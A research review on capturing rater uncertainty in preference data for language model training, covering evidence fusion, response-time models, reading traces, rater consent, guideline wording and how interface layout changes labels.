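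Subjective logic similarly represents an opinion on a yes/no question as belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1 just as support, opposition and hesitation do. According to *Cumulative and Averaging Fission of Beliefs* (2007), an opinion without uncertainty is an ordinary probability, and one that is all uncertainty is "vacuous". A formula converts between opinions and amounts of evidence. It gives (0.45, 0.45, 0.1) for the careful itinerary rater with nine points on each side and (0, 0, 1) for the rater who read only the headings.

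This link provides a principled way to combine raters' answers. Suppose an informed rater answers (0.7, 0.1, 0.2) and a hesitant one answers (0.1, 0.1, 0.8). A simple average is (0.4, 0.1, 0.5), which loses much of the informed rater's information. The fusion rule that *Subjective Logic Encodings* (Vasilakes, Zerva and Ananiadou, 2025) uses for annotations gives about (0.69, 0.12, 0.19), because the hesitant rater contributes little evidence.

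The rule adds up the raters' evidence as if it were independent, so uncertainty always shrinks as more people answer, even if the same confident tone misled them all.

This method recovered the true distribution of labels better than majority votes or vote shares did in simulations with ten annotators of varying reliability and confidence. Vasilakes and colleagues simulated the annotators because they knew of no real dataset that recorded reliability, confidence and disagreement together.

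### Can raters give two independent numbers?

Thierry and colleagues had workers tick names and choose a phrase, then computed the belief functions from those answers. In one campaign with 100 workers and five names per photograph, 57% of the answers contained more than one name. The researchers had told workers that there was no penalty for being uncertain or imprecise, which probably encouraged them to select several.

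The two answers are related, however. *Estimation of the qualification and behavior of a contributor* (2023) cites an earlier crowd experiment in which people were more certain when their answers were less precise. This makes sense, because "carrion crow or rook" is a safer claim than "rook". A developer therefore needs to look at how many names a worker ticked to interpret the worker's certainty.

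In Curley's study, people did answer directly with belief functions, but they judged hypothetical legal cases with one to three pieces of evidence, a far simpler task than comparing two long itineraries. In *What I Disbelieve* (2026), people graded their disbelief in statements and their opposites, for example that a property in Toronto would or would not gain value. The theory behind that experiment rules out disbelieving both a statement and its opposite, so the researchers included a question to check that participants used the two scales consistently.

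Du's raters had two hours of training and 100 practice examples, and Du warns that people may interpret the dimensions differently. No experiment covered here tests whether untrained raters of model responses can set support and opposition separately. Many would probably treat the second slider as the reverse of the first, which would leave hesitation near zero.

Asking for hesitation directly may be easier. *A Model-Based Fuzzy Analysis of Questionnaires* mentions systems that establish hesitation first and calculate opposition from it. For response pairs, a form could ask which response is better, and then how much of what mattered the rater could check. A rater who can't follow the proofs in the responses can answer "almost nothing" without learning what a degree of opposition is.

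### Why close choices take longer

Designers can also look for hesitation without asking raters about it, most simply by recording how long each choice takes. Psychologists often explain these response times with the drift-diffusion model.

A rater comparing A and B keeps a running total of impressions, which starts at zero. Impressions that favour A raise the total, and those that favour B lower it. Impressions are noisy, so the total fluctuates, but on average it drifts towards the response the rater values more. The speed of the drift, v, is the difference in value between the two. The rater chooses A when the total reaches an upper limit, b, and B when it reaches −b. The total usually reaches b quickly if A is much better, but takes longer to reach either limit if the two are close in value.

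Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, give the formulas:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2bv))

average time = (b / v) × tanh(bv)

Here tanh is a standard function that rises from 0 towards 1 as its input grows. When v is 0, the average time is b². The first formula is the Bradley–Terry model with 2bv as the score gap. With b at 1 and time in arbitrary units, the formulas give:

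| Difference in value (v) | A chosen | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 73% | 0.92 |
| 1 | 88% | 0.76 |
| 2 | 98.2% | 0.48 |
| 3 | 99.8% | 0.33 |

When the difference increases from 2 to 3, the choices barely change, but the average time falls by almost a third. When it increases from 0 to 0.5, the choices change a lot, but the average time changes by only 8%. Response times are therefore better for separating strong preferences from very strong ones than for separating a slight preference from none. This limits their use as a measure of hesitation, even if raters behave exactly as the model assumes.

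The limit b represents caution. A rater with b at 2 who sees a difference of 1 makes the same choices as a rater with b at 1 who sees a difference of 2, but takes four times as long. Response times can therefore provide some of the information about strength that choices lack. But a single slow answer could come from a close pair or from a careful rater.

### Training on response times

When b is 1, v equals the average choice divided by the average time, with each choice of A counted as 1 and each choice of B as −1. At a difference of 2, for example, the average choice is 0.96 and the average time is 0.48, so v is 2.

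Developers rarely have enough answers for one pair to calculate an average response time, so they have to predict it. A bad prediction distorts the estimated preference. Sawarni and colleagues designed a loss that greatly reduces this distortion. In their experiments, training with this loss recovered the true scores more accurately than training on choices alone. The advantage grew with the size of the scores, as expected from the table.

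All the choices and response times were simulated, even in the test that used Pick-a-Pic, a real collection of roughly 500,000 examples of AI-generated images. An existing scoring model supplied the "true" preferences, and the drift-diffusion model generated the choices and times from them. The results show that the method works if people's behaviour follows the drift-diffusion model, but not whether it does.

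Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, consider raters who want different things. In the earlier example, 60 raters find A slightly better and 40 find B much better. Plain votes favour A, but if the 40 answer much faster, their times suggest that the average preference is for B. Echenique and colleagues prove that choices and times together can recover the average preference, even if each anonymous rater judges only one pair, provided that all raters have the same limit b.

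Besides running simulations, they used 13,793 real choices that 98 people made between a smaller sum of money today and $10 later. They measured how similar their estimates were to the average of the participants' individual preferences, with a score of 1 meaning a perfect match. Their method reached about 0.998, while estimates from choices alone levelled off at 0.993 to 0.994. The gain is small, and choosing between two sums takes almost no reading, unlike comparing language model responses.

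### ResponseRank on simulated and real raters

*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) makes weaker assumptions about time. It groups comparisons, for instance by rater, and uses only the order of the times within each group. If a rater took 1.2 seconds for one comparison and 2.3 for another, training pushes the model to give the first a larger score gap. The size of the time difference has no effect, so one very long pause can't dominate the result. A comparison alone in its group gets the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss.

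In simulations where some groups of answers were systematically slower than others, ResponseRank matched ordinary training with 61% to 83% as much data. Shuffling the answer times made it perform clearly worse, so the improvement came from the times.

They then used MultiPref, the dataset of real comparisons described earlier, with recorded times from 227 crowd workers. Different versions of ResponseRank ranked the comparisons by time, by the raters' stated preference strength or by how far the four raters agreed. The team trained each version 30 times and tested it on RewardBench 2, a newer version of the reward model test mentioned earlier.

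| Source of the ranking | Result on real comparisons |
|---|---|
| Response time | Poor; Kaufmann and colleagues found it uninformative about strength |
| Stated strength (slight or clear) | +0.6 points, not statistically significant |
| Agreement among four raters | +3.0 points |

The method worked with agreement, which suggests that the times were the problem. MultiPref's raters also answered questions about helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness and justified their choices, so the recorded times included much more than the decision. Kaufmann and colleagues give this as the likely reason the times didn't work. A developer could avoid the problem by stopping the timer at the first click, before any other question appears.

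### What else takes time

Even an accurately measured response time includes reading as well as hesitation. It also depends on how fast the rater reads, whether they are interrupted, and whether they are paid per item and hurrying. In *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings* (2026), making a chatbot dialogue more complex raised people's average response time from 15 to 28 seconds in one set of experiments.

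A developer can account for differences in reading speed by comparing each rater's times only with that rater's other times on pairs of similar length. Suppose a fast reader takes 40 and 60 seconds for two such pairs, and a slow reader takes 200 and 300. If the developer pools the times and treats a quicker choice as a stronger preference, both of the fast reader's preferences look stronger than either of the slow reader's. Compared within each reader, the times suggest only that the first preference was stronger than the second.

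Burleigh (2026) shows in *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* how much cleaning recorded judgment times need. Three experts each judged whether students had met certain criteria in conversations with an AI about mathematics. The median judgment took 4.1 seconds and the longest took more than 24 hours, probably because someone left the page open. Burleigh capped each expert's times at that expert's 95th percentile, expressed them relative to the expert's usual pace, and took the median of the three resulting values for each of the 2,100 decisions.

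After this cleaning, the 213 decisions on which the experts split were slower than the unanimous ones by 0.93 standard deviations. This large difference is better evidence than any simulation that people take longer over contested items. But unanimous decisions were nine times as common. If both groups' times followed bell curves with the same spread, a threshold that caught half of the split decisions would also catch about 330 unanimous ones, or three for every split decision it caught. Developers could use slow answers to choose items for a second look, but not as labels of doubt.

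Grouping response times by rater and by eight bands of text length still didn't make them helpful in ResponseRank's test on MultiPref. Grouping can't remove the effect of a phone call during one item, or separate the effect of a hard topic from that of a close choice between responses. Finer groups make comparisons between times fairer, but leave fewer times to compare.

Speed isn't proof of carelessness either. The quickest of the seven story raters kept a steady pace. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* reports that excluding this person changed the overall result about as much as excluding some much slower raters did.

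### Following the reader's mouse

Recording where people read can show how they spent their time. For *Tracing How Annotators Think* (de Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025), 300 people recruited through Prolific compared pairs of chatbot responses and chose the more helpful one. The screen blurred all the text except the part under the mouse, so mouse movements approximated eye movements. Three people judged each of the 1,000 pairs, which came from Anthropic's 2022 data.

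Raters reread text in 54% of cases. They returned to the response they eventually chose more often (38.4%) than to the one they rejected (25.4%), perhaps for a last check. They also skipped more words in the rejected response, mostly near the end.

Raters who agreed with each other were more likely to return to a section, while those who disagreed were more likely to go back and forth between the two responses. A developer who counted every return as hesitation would therefore mix signs of agreement with signs of disagreement. Raters reread responses equally often whether or not they were similar in meaning.

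Raters who disagreed also read more slowly, at 338 milliseconds per word compared with 315. Over two responses of average length, about 272 words in total, the slower pace adds roughly 6 seconds, while an extra 100 words of text would add more than 30 seconds. The difference is real on average but far too small to use for judging whether a particular rater was unsure.

De Langis and colleagues interpret the back-and-forth reading as indecision. That is plausible, but they asked raters for the reason behind each choice, not for their confidence. Another study could test this by asking "How sure are you?" after each choice and checking whether raters go back and forth more when they are less sure. Thierry and colleagues' bird interface recorded every name and certainty level that a worker selected and then changed, and these changes might be a more direct sign of indecision.

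### Consent to being timed and tracked

Raters who know that a form records their clicks may not expect it to record their pauses, abandoned answers and mouse movements too. De Langis and colleagues obtained informed consent, anonymised the data before analysing it, and warn that behavioural data can identify people. They also recommend higher pay for raters who use such an interface, because participants in their pilot study complained mainly that the blurred text slowed them down.

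Echenique and colleagues promote response times as nearly free to record, with no need to identify or track anyone. This holds for their method because it assumes that all raters are equally cautious. Without that assumption, a developer has to know which answers came from the same person to compare them with that person's usual pace. Random codes can replace names, but the developer still has a record of how each person works.

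Consent means less if a rater who refuses loses the job, so a developer who wants it to be voluntary has to offer the same work without tracking. Raters also need to know whether the times will affect their pay. De Langis and colleagues suggest flagging unusually fast reading as possibly low in quality. If raters learn that fast answers lead to rejected work, they can wait a few seconds before clicking, which makes an easy choice look difficult. A developer who wants to use times as evidence of doubt should therefore not use them to discipline raters, and should promise raters this in advance.

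## What guidelines should tell raters about uncertain answers

A promise like this belongs in the guidelines, the written instructions that raters read before they start. The guidelines also define what each button means, so that raters don't use "slightly better" both for small differences and for suspicions they can't confirm.

### What each level of preference means

The HelpSteer2 guidelines that Wang and colleagues published define the levels mainly by features of the responses:

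| Answer | Main conditions |
|---|---|
| Slightly better | The difference is minor or a matter of personal preference, and the responses don't differ in correctness or in how well they follow instructions |
| Better | One response is clearly better, but the other is still appropriate |
| Much better | Only one response is correct, or only one follows the instructions, or they differ greatly in readability and formatting |

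This is more useful than leaving raters to decide what "much" means, because a rater who finds only one response correct knows which button to press, whatever their temperament.

The definitions work badly for a rater who suspects an error but can't confirm it. Suppose a rater thinks there is a 55% chance that proof A is valid and proof B is not. "Slightly better" would express this doubt, but the definitions reserve it for equally correct responses, so a rater who follows them literally answers "A is much better". NVIDIA's weighted training counts this guess three times as much as a confident judgment that one kettle response is slightly better. Another rater with the same doubt may treat the proofs as equally correct and call B slightly better because its formatting is neater.

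The lowest level also limits how strongly raters can express taste. A rater who loves the funny poem and can't stand the moving one has a strong preference, but it is personal, so "slightly better" seems like the right choice.

Clarity and formatting can justify any of the three levels, depending on whether the rater considers the difference minor, clear or major. Worked examples could show where to draw these lines, but the printed example for "better" makes them less clear. It compares two short paragraphs on the benefits of renewable energy. According to the sample justification, they "approach the prompt from slightly different angles", and one "could consider" the first better because of some additional information. That sounds like a slight preference, but "better" is meant for a clearly better response. A rater who learns from the example will click "better" more readily than one who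 learns from the definition. The full guidelines contain more examples, which may be clearer.

### How a length rule turns indifference into a preference

HelpSteer2's raters had to prefer the shorter of two tied responses, so they could unanimously favour a response when none of them had a preference. A reward model trained on these ratings can learn to favour shorter responses even if raters had no opinion about length. Suppose a fifth of all pairs are ties, and length has no influence on the rest. The shorter response wins every tie and half of the remaining pairs, or 60% overall. For a reward model that used only length, the best-fitting score gap would be ln(60/40), or 0.41, in favour of the shorter response. Weighting pairs by preference strength reduces this gap, because ties count only 1. If the other pairs count 2 on average, the gap is 0.22.

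A developer may well want the shorter of two equally good responses, but raters don't need to apply that rule, because software can count words. If raters mark such pairs as ties, the developer can add a preference for brevity afterwards and decide how strong it should be. If they mark the shorter response "slightly better" instead, nobody can later separate the ties from small differences in quality.

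### When criteria conflict

HelpSteer2's raters had to put instruction following first, then correctness, then formatting, then clarity. Using a format the user had requested counted as instruction following.

Suppose a user asks for a table of safe cooking temperatures. Response A is a table, but it lists a dangerously low 55 °C for chicken. Response B gives the right temperatures in a paragraph. Since instruction following comes before correctness, A should win. But the guidelines also give the core instruction more weight than the details, and a rater could argue that safe temperatures are the core of this request. The definition of "better" even seems to allow a response that misses some instructions to beat one that is wrong, which would let B win. Wang and colleagues may have meant only that a response missing some instructions beats one missing all of them, and that a misleading response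 beats a wrong one.

A rater who hesitates here knows enough about the responses and is unsure only about the policy. It would help to add one sentence to the guidelines, "A dangerous error outweighs any formatting request." More time or advice from a food scientist wouldn't clarify the policy.

Another solution is to ask about each criterion separately. *Can Language Models Imagine Without Seeing?* (2026) had people compare image ideas that language models had described in words. Each screen asked about one quality: how useful the idea was for the brief, how concrete a picture the description created, or how well it avoided clichés. A rater could prefer one response for its vivid description and the other for its usefulness, without deciding which mattered more. The developer decides that later, openly, and can change the decision. This method requires three judgments per pair instead of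 one.

### Ties, flags and missing knowledge

The same study gave raters a tie button, which they could use only if neither response was a "stable, explainable winner", because both were similarly strong, both were similarly weak, or their advantages cancelled out. If one response had a clear advantage, raters were not to choose a tie merely because they felt uncertain.

Raters could also flag an item for review if, for example, the text was cut off or the brief was ambiguous. They were not supposed to flag an item for being difficult or close, and they still had to answer where possible. This rule is worth copying because it separates broken items from hard ones.

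Three people judged each of the 720 items. All three agreed on 62.5% of the items, and Fleiss' kappa was 0.596. The majority answer was "tie" for 115 items, or about one in six, so people still used the button despite the strict wording.

The guidelines give a rater who can't judge no honest way to answer. This matters little for image ideas, because most people can say which description they find easier to picture. But under the same rules, a rater who couldn't judge between two proofs would have to guess. Calling the proofs tied would mean claiming they are equally good, which the rater doesn't know, and flagging them would break the rule against flagging difficult items.

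Definitions can also leave some cases without a suitable answer option. *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026) describes a small Arabic–English model trained to follow an expert-written framework grounded in Islamic ethics. To test the model, three experts chose between "A is better", "B is better", "tie" and "both fail". A tie meant that both responses were of comparably high quality, and "both fail" meant that neither was adequate or that both contained critical errors. Two adequate but unremarkable responses fit neither definition. The experts differed considerably in how often they chose "both fail", possibly in part because the boundaries between the options were unclear.

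### When to search, when to stop and when to skip

HelpSteer2's raters had to search the internet when they were unsure whether a response was correct. Searching helps a rater check a claim about train times, but not choose between two poems. The printed rules don't include a stopping point, so a conscientious rater could spend a minute or an hour on the same claim, and a rater paid per item would lose money by spending the hour. Searching can also remove justified doubt. In the experiment by Recchia and colleagues described earlier, online research made freelancers more confident in the model's wrong answers as well as its right ones.

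A guideline can tell raters to check only the claims that could change their rating. A rater comparing two itineraries for Japan doesn't need to check a museum's opening hours if both recommend it on the same day, but does need to check a night train that only one of them depends on. The guideline should also set a time limit for checking, and the developer should pay raters for that time.

Raters then need to know what to do if the search fails. HelpSteer2's raters could skip tasks that they couldn't rate effectively, but the printed ranking rules contain no test for this, so one rater may skip anything unfamiliar while another skips only what they can't understand at all. A more concrete test would be "After searching, would you still be guessing which response is correct?" Raters who answer yes should choose "cannot tell", which records their doubt. Raters would then need to skip only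 when a page doesn't load or they don't want to read the material.

### Doubt in the response and doubt in the rater

If a question has no definite answer, HelpSteer2's raters should prefer the response that expresses uncertainty. Suppose a user asks whether house prices in Leeds will fall next year. The rater should prefer a response that explains the arguments on both sides to a flat "yes". The rater can be completely sure of this preference, even though the preferred response expresses uncertainty.

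Raters can easily confuse the uncertainty a response expresses with their own. Suppose a user asks whether 2,147,483,647 is a prime number. One response correctly says that it is, and the other says that this is hard to establish with certainty. A rater who doesn't know the answer may reward the second response for seeming honest. If enough raters do this, the model learns to be vague about questions that have definite answers. Guidelines should therefore tell raters to consider whether anyone could answer the question firmly, even if they couldn't themselves.

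The experts in *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* found some responses too certain about questions on which scholars disagree. They found that others dwelt on the disagreement instead of giving an answer that the framework supported, or stayed noncommittal when the user had asked for a judgment. A rule that simply rewards caution would correct the overconfidence but encourage these evasive answers.

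### Applying a rule or reporting a view

Raters also need to know whose standard to use. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) distinguish prescriptive guidelines, which tell all raters to apply one rule, from descriptive guidelines, which ask raters to report their own beliefs. A company that wants a model to follow its content policy needs prescriptive guidelines, while a researcher studying what different people find insulting needs descriptive ones.

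The team tested the difference on 200 Twitter posts that were difficult because earlier annotators had split two to one over whether each was hateful. Sixty Mechanical Turk workers in the UK, in three groups of 20, labelled all 200 as hateful or not.

| Group | Question and instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
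| Prescriptive | "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?", with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Control | The prescriptive question, with a one-sentence definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Detailed guidelines greatly raised agreement, while a short definition left it about as low as asking for personal views. Workers without detailed rules probably fell back on their own opinions. The results show that people can apply the same rules consistently, but not that the prescriptive labels were more accurate. The posts were also much shorter than most model responses.

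The workers had no "unsure" button, but the distinction explains what such a button would mean. Take the reply that calls a user a "muppet":

| | Prescriptive | Descriptive |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Does the reply break our rule against insults? | Do you find the reply insulting? |
| "Unsure" means | The rule doesn't settle the case, or the rater can't apply it | The rater has no settled view |
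| What the developer should do | Improve the rule or the training, or ask an expert | Keep "unsure" as a result |

Under prescriptive guidelines, the developer also needs to know which rule made the rater unsure. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes that annotators report the guidelines they relied on along with the label, because this information is otherwise lost. If a rater marks "unsure" and adds the note "rule 4: friendly teasing", the developer knows which part of the guidelines to rewrite.

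Under descriptive guidelines, uncertain answers may not need correcting. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that a developer must ask whether answers are preferences at all before asking how to combine them. An "unsure" button lets people without an opinion say so, so the developer doesn't have to identify them from inconsistent answers.

Detailed rules don't guarantee agreement. The three experts who tested the Arabic–English model had led the teams that put its framework into practice, but when they independently compared three pairs of models on their responses to 150 prompts, their overall kappa was 0.142. For the two most similar models it was 0.036, which is close to chance.

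Röttger and colleagues treat disagreement under prescriptive guidelines as a problem to fix, because either someone has misapplied the rules or the rules are inadequate. The three experts' judgments were instead pooled to preserve the full range of expert opinion, as one would do with descriptive data. Pooling is defensible for comparing whole models, since each expert favoured the models trained on the new data over the original one. The pooled judgments are much weaker evidence about which response to a particular prompt follows the framework.

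Kraus and Kroll warn against trying to define vague concepts exhaustively, because rigid rules can keep raters from using the ordinary understanding that a developer wants to capture. They distinguish tasks with observable answers, such as counting words, from tasks that depend on people's backgrounds and beliefs, such as identifying sexist language. Many tasks lie in between. They recommend that developers run a small pilot, then check whether each disagreement comes from unclear instructions or from real differences in judgment.

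HelpSteer2's guidelines mix the two approaches. Raters must apply criteria in a fixed order, may use personal preference for small differences, and must follow a rule for ties. All three kinds of judgment can produce a rating of "slightly better".

### Can training or wording change people's answers?

*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) tested whether explanations, training and different questions could make people judge in a particular way. Participants saw a simple computer game in which a delivery vehicle moves around a grid. Each move loses 1 point, a coin earns 1, and reaching the destination earns 50. They compared two short paths from the same starting square.

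There are two sensible ways to compare such paths. Suppose the destination is five moves away. Path A goes three squares in the wrong direction, collects a coin and scores −2 points. Path B goes three squares toward the destination and scores −3. Partial return counts only the points collected so far, so A is better by that standard. Regret measures how far decisions fall short of the best possible play, and B has less of it because it leaves the vehicle two moves from its destination instead of eight.

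The researchers taught everyone the scoring rules, then tried to move different groups toward one standard or the other:

| Change | People per group | Shift toward points collected | Shift toward quality of decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant score shown beside each path | 39 to 43 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Training in the same game | 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Training, then judging a different game | 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | No |
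| Different question | 9 | Small (p < 0.05) | Not significant |

Here p is the probability of a difference at least this large if the change had no effect. The tests compare individual judgments, many of which came from the same nine or ten people, so the p-values probably make the smaller experiments look more conclusive than they are.

Showing participants the scores worked without any instruction to use them, but a developer who already knew the true scores wouldn't need raters. Training is practical but tiring. People who learned to calculate regret in one game reported more trouble concentrating than those who learned to add up points, and they didn't apply that method measurably more in another game. They also had less room to change, because people in the control group already tended to judge by the quality of decisions.

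Changing the question is the easiest method. Compared with the neutral question "Which path do you prefer?", asking which path had "better immediate outcomes" made raters slightly more likely to judge by points collected. Asking which path reflected "better decision-making" had no significant effect.

In another experiment, the researchers added tunnels that moved the vehicle to a random place. They asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to make people also consider where the vehicle ended up. The question had no significant effect of this kind, but it unintentionally made answers reflect the quality of decisions more. Guideline writers can't assume that raters will read a question as intended.

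Changing people's answers usually helped the system learn a useful scoring function. But after people had learned to judge by points collected, the system did worse than it did with the control group's answers. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of recovering the scores from that kind of judgment.

The experiments didn't involve language model responses, and the researchers excluded "can't tell" answers. The results therefore show that instructions can change what people's preferences refer to, but not that instructions make people report doubt more accurately.

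When raters compare AI agents on tasks with many steps, the agent with the better outcome may not have made the better decisions. For example, one agent may delete old files without a backup and cause no harm, while another makes a backup first and runs out of time. A rater may understand both records and still not know which to prefer. The guidelines should specify whether to judge the result or the way the agent worked, or ask about each separately.

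### Should guidelines include examples of doubt?

Examples can help raters use labels such as "much better" in the same way. Raters in the video study differed widely in how readily they chose that label. The raters of image ideas saw borderline cases in advance, such as an idea that was useful but clichéd and a description that was vivid but didn't follow the brief. Kraus and Kroll recommend practice rounds in which raters can ask questions and get feedback.

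Examples of the "correct" amount of doubt are riskier. If the guidelines show two itineraries and give 60% as the right level of confidence, raters will tend to enter about 60% for similar pairs. The developer may then mistake answers copied from the guideline writer's estimate for independent agreement. Pavlovic and colleagues left such examples out of their digit study to avoid steering people's answers.

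A guideline can avoid most of this danger by describing the rater's situation instead of telling raters to doubt a particular item. For example, "If you have read both proofs and can't follow the third step of either, choose 'cannot tell'" explains when to use the button without suggesting that proofs should make everyone unsure. For prescriptive tasks, the developer can also show borderline items and explain how the rule applies to them, but for descriptive tasks even these examples could impose the writer's view. None of these teams compared guidelines with and without examples of doubt, so the arguments for and against including them rest mostly on reasoning.

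### What admitting doubt costs the rater

The guidelines should state whether answering "cannot tell" affects a rater's pay, quality scores and access to later work. Raters who don't know how a developer treats the answer may reasonably expect a penalty, because many requesters reject answers that differ from the majority. The ranking rules printed for HelpSteer2 don't mention any of these effects.

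If guidelines promise that raters won't be penalized for expressing uncertainty, the promise has to be true. If a vendor's software flags everyone who chooses "cannot tell" more than ten times a day, raters will soon tell one another. A developer who worries that raters will choose "cannot tell" to avoid reading the responses can ask for a reason each time and include a few pairs that any attentive reader could judge. A rater who often chooses "cannot tell" on those pairs probably isn't reading. Payment rules of the kind described earlier can also discourage guessing, but only if some questions have known answers.

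### A specimen guideline

The following example guideline, which nobody has tested, is for a prescriptive task in which raters compare two chatbot responses. Raters can choose one of three levels of preference for either response, or answer "equally good", "equally bad" or "cannot tell". They report their confidence in a separate question.

| Sentence for raters | Reason |
|---|---|
| "Choose the response that serves the user better under the rules on this page, even if you would have written different rules." | Raters know that they are applying a policy and not voting on it. |
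| "A serious factual error outweighs a missed formatting request." | This settles a conflict, such as the one over cooking temperatures, before raters meet it. |
| "'Slightly better' means the user would hardly notice the difference, and 'much better' means the other response would let the user down badly." | The levels describe consequences for the user, so they mean the same for poems and proofs. |
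| "Report the size of the difference here and how sure you are in the next question." | A rater can report a large difference with little confidence. |
| "If you have compared both responses and no difference matters, choose 'equally good' or 'equally bad', whatever their length." | Indifference doesn't turn into a preference for short responses. |
| "Look up a claim if it could change your answer, but stop after five minutes." | Raters don't check irrelevant details or work unpaid for an hour. A pilot should show whether five minutes is enough. |
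| "If you would still be guessing, choose 'cannot tell' and mark the reason: knowledge, time, unclear prompt or unclear rule." | Each reason calls for a different remedy, such as an expert, a longer time limit or a better rule. |
| "Reward a response for expressing uncertainty only if nobody could answer the question firmly." | Raters don't reward vagueness because they don't know the answer themselves. |
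| "Skip an item only if the page is faulty or you do not want to read the material." | A skip no longer hides doubt about the responses. |
| "We pay the same for every answer, and choosing 'cannot tell' will not affect your future work." | Raters have no financial reason to guess. The developer must leave this out if it isn't true. |

For a descriptive task, the developer would replace the first two sentences with "Tell us which response you prefer, and don't try to guess what we or other people would choose." The levels would then describe how much the rater prefers a response, and the reasons for "cannot tell" would include "I have no settled view".

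## How the interface changes the answers

Even when the guidelines are clear, how the screen is arranged can change the labels. The best evidence comes from experiments in which people judge the same items using different versions of the interface. Most of these experiments used tweets or summaries, and only a few used chatbot responses.

### The same tweets in five layouts

In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) recruited 917 people in the United States to judge 3,000 tweets. Raters decided whether each tweet contained hate speech, offensive language, both, or neither. Everyone read the same definitions and examples, but the researchers randomly assigned each rater to one of five layouts. Three raters judged each tweet in each layout.

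| Layout | Offensive language | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| One screen, select all that apply | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all again for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all again for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

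Raters applied both labels least often on the single screen. This fits the survey finding that people usually select fewer options when they choose from a list than when they answer yes or no to each one. Kern and colleagues suspect that the single screen is the most common layout in practice because it takes the fewest clicks.

When raters went through all their tweets twice, they used a label more often if it came in the first round. Tiredness may have affected the second round. When each tweet had two screens, their order mattered much less. Kern and colleagues report a highly significant difference in hate speech labels between the two orders (t = 5.93), but the gap is only 1.4 percentage points. A gap of that size would give a t of only about 2.1, even if all 18,000 or so judgments were independent.

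The direction of these effects is hard to predict. In an earlier experiment by Beck and colleagues (2022), which Kern and colleagues summarise, the single screen produced the most offensive-language labels instead of the fewest. Raters using it labelled 40.0% of tweets offensive, compared with 35.4% and 33.8% for the two orders on separate screens.

The majority labels for individual tweets also differed between layouts. Krippendorff's alpha between pairs of layouts was 0.63 to 0.74 for offensive language and 0.48 to 0.60 for hate speech. Each layout had its own raters, so ordinary disagreement between people accounts for some of the difference. A second group of raters using the same layout would have shown how much.

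The researchers then trained BERT, a language model from 2018, on the labels from each layout. They tested the trained models on tweets labelled in all five layouts, using balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on tweets with and without the label. For offensive language, the models trained on single-screen labels scored 77.2%, and the others scored 79.2% to 80.2%. For hate speech, scores ranged from 68.1% to 70.4%. Models did no better on labels from their own layout than on labels from other layouts. The layouts may therefore have mainly changed how readily raters applied a label, rather than which kinds of tweets they applied it to.

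### Do language models react in the same way?

Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, gave the same tweets to seven newer language models, including GPT-5.4 and Llama 4, using 12 versions of the task. The labels hardly changed when they repeated a version with the same model (median kappa 0.91), but median agreement fell to 0.76 when they changed the version.

The models' labels varied more between versions of the interface than people's did. Across the five layouts shown to people, the standard deviation was 3.3 percentage points for the share of tweets labelled offensive and 2.7 points for the share labelled hate speech. For the models, it was 4.6 and 5.1 points across the six versions that, like the human ones, didn't ask for confidence. This comparison is rough because the human and model versions weren't the same. But asking for both labels together lowered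 people's rate of offensive-language labels by about 6 points and raised the models' rate by 2.7. A developer who tests a layout on a language model therefore can't assume that people will react the same way.

Asking the models for their confidence changed their labels too. The share of tweets they labeled offensive rose by 2.3 percentage points, and the share they labeled hate speech fell by 1 point. Kern and colleagues never asked their raters for confidence, so it is unclear whether the question affects people similarly. Developers who add a confidence question should check whether it changes the labels.

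### Interfaces for comparing model-written text

Gooding, Werner and Cărbune (2023), in *A Pilot Study on Annotation Interfaces for Summary Comparisons*, tested a new interface with six trained raters at Google. In the old interface, raters picked the best of five summaries. In the new one, they ranked as many of the best summaries as they liked and could highlight a word everywhere it appeared in the article and summaries. Raters' agreement on the top choice, measured by average kappa, was 0.59 with the old interface and 0.46 with the new one.

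The lower agreement may have causes other than the highlighting tool. The task had become harder, each interface was used on a different batch of 500 documents, and the raters had used the old interface for six months. Kappa for the last 100 annotations in the new interface was 0.52, so practice may have helped. All six raters called the highlighting useful, but one never used it. Gooding and colleagues suggest that employees may feel they have to praise a new tool, which is a good reason to record how raters use it as well as what they say about it.

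*DxHF* (2025) tested a tool that uses GPT-4 to break each of two chatbot responses into short claims, link similar claims between them and fade the less relevant ones. Each of 160 crowd workers judged five pairs of responses with the tool and five in a plain side-by-side view, and the researchers balanced which came first. Workers chose the response marked as better in the original dataset 66.3% of the time with the tool and 61.6% without it (p = 0.03). They took 18 seconds longer on average with the tool. Among the 138 participants who had expressed some doubt, the gain was 6.4 percentage points.

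This is encouraging for hesitant raters, but the study used only ten pairs, so a gain of 47 points on one pair and none on the rest would produce the same average. The "correct" answers are also uncertain. They came from Anthropic's 2022 preference data, and *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) puts the agreement between Anthropic's researchers and the people who labelled that data at 63%.

A better interface may also change scores without changing which model ranks first. In *Pearmut* (2026), ten people scored three translation systems using two tools. The best system averaged 91.9 with one tool and 95.4 with the other, while the worst averaged 33.6 and 33.4. The ranking stayed the same, but neighbouring systems were more than 25 points apart, so only a very large effect could have changed it.

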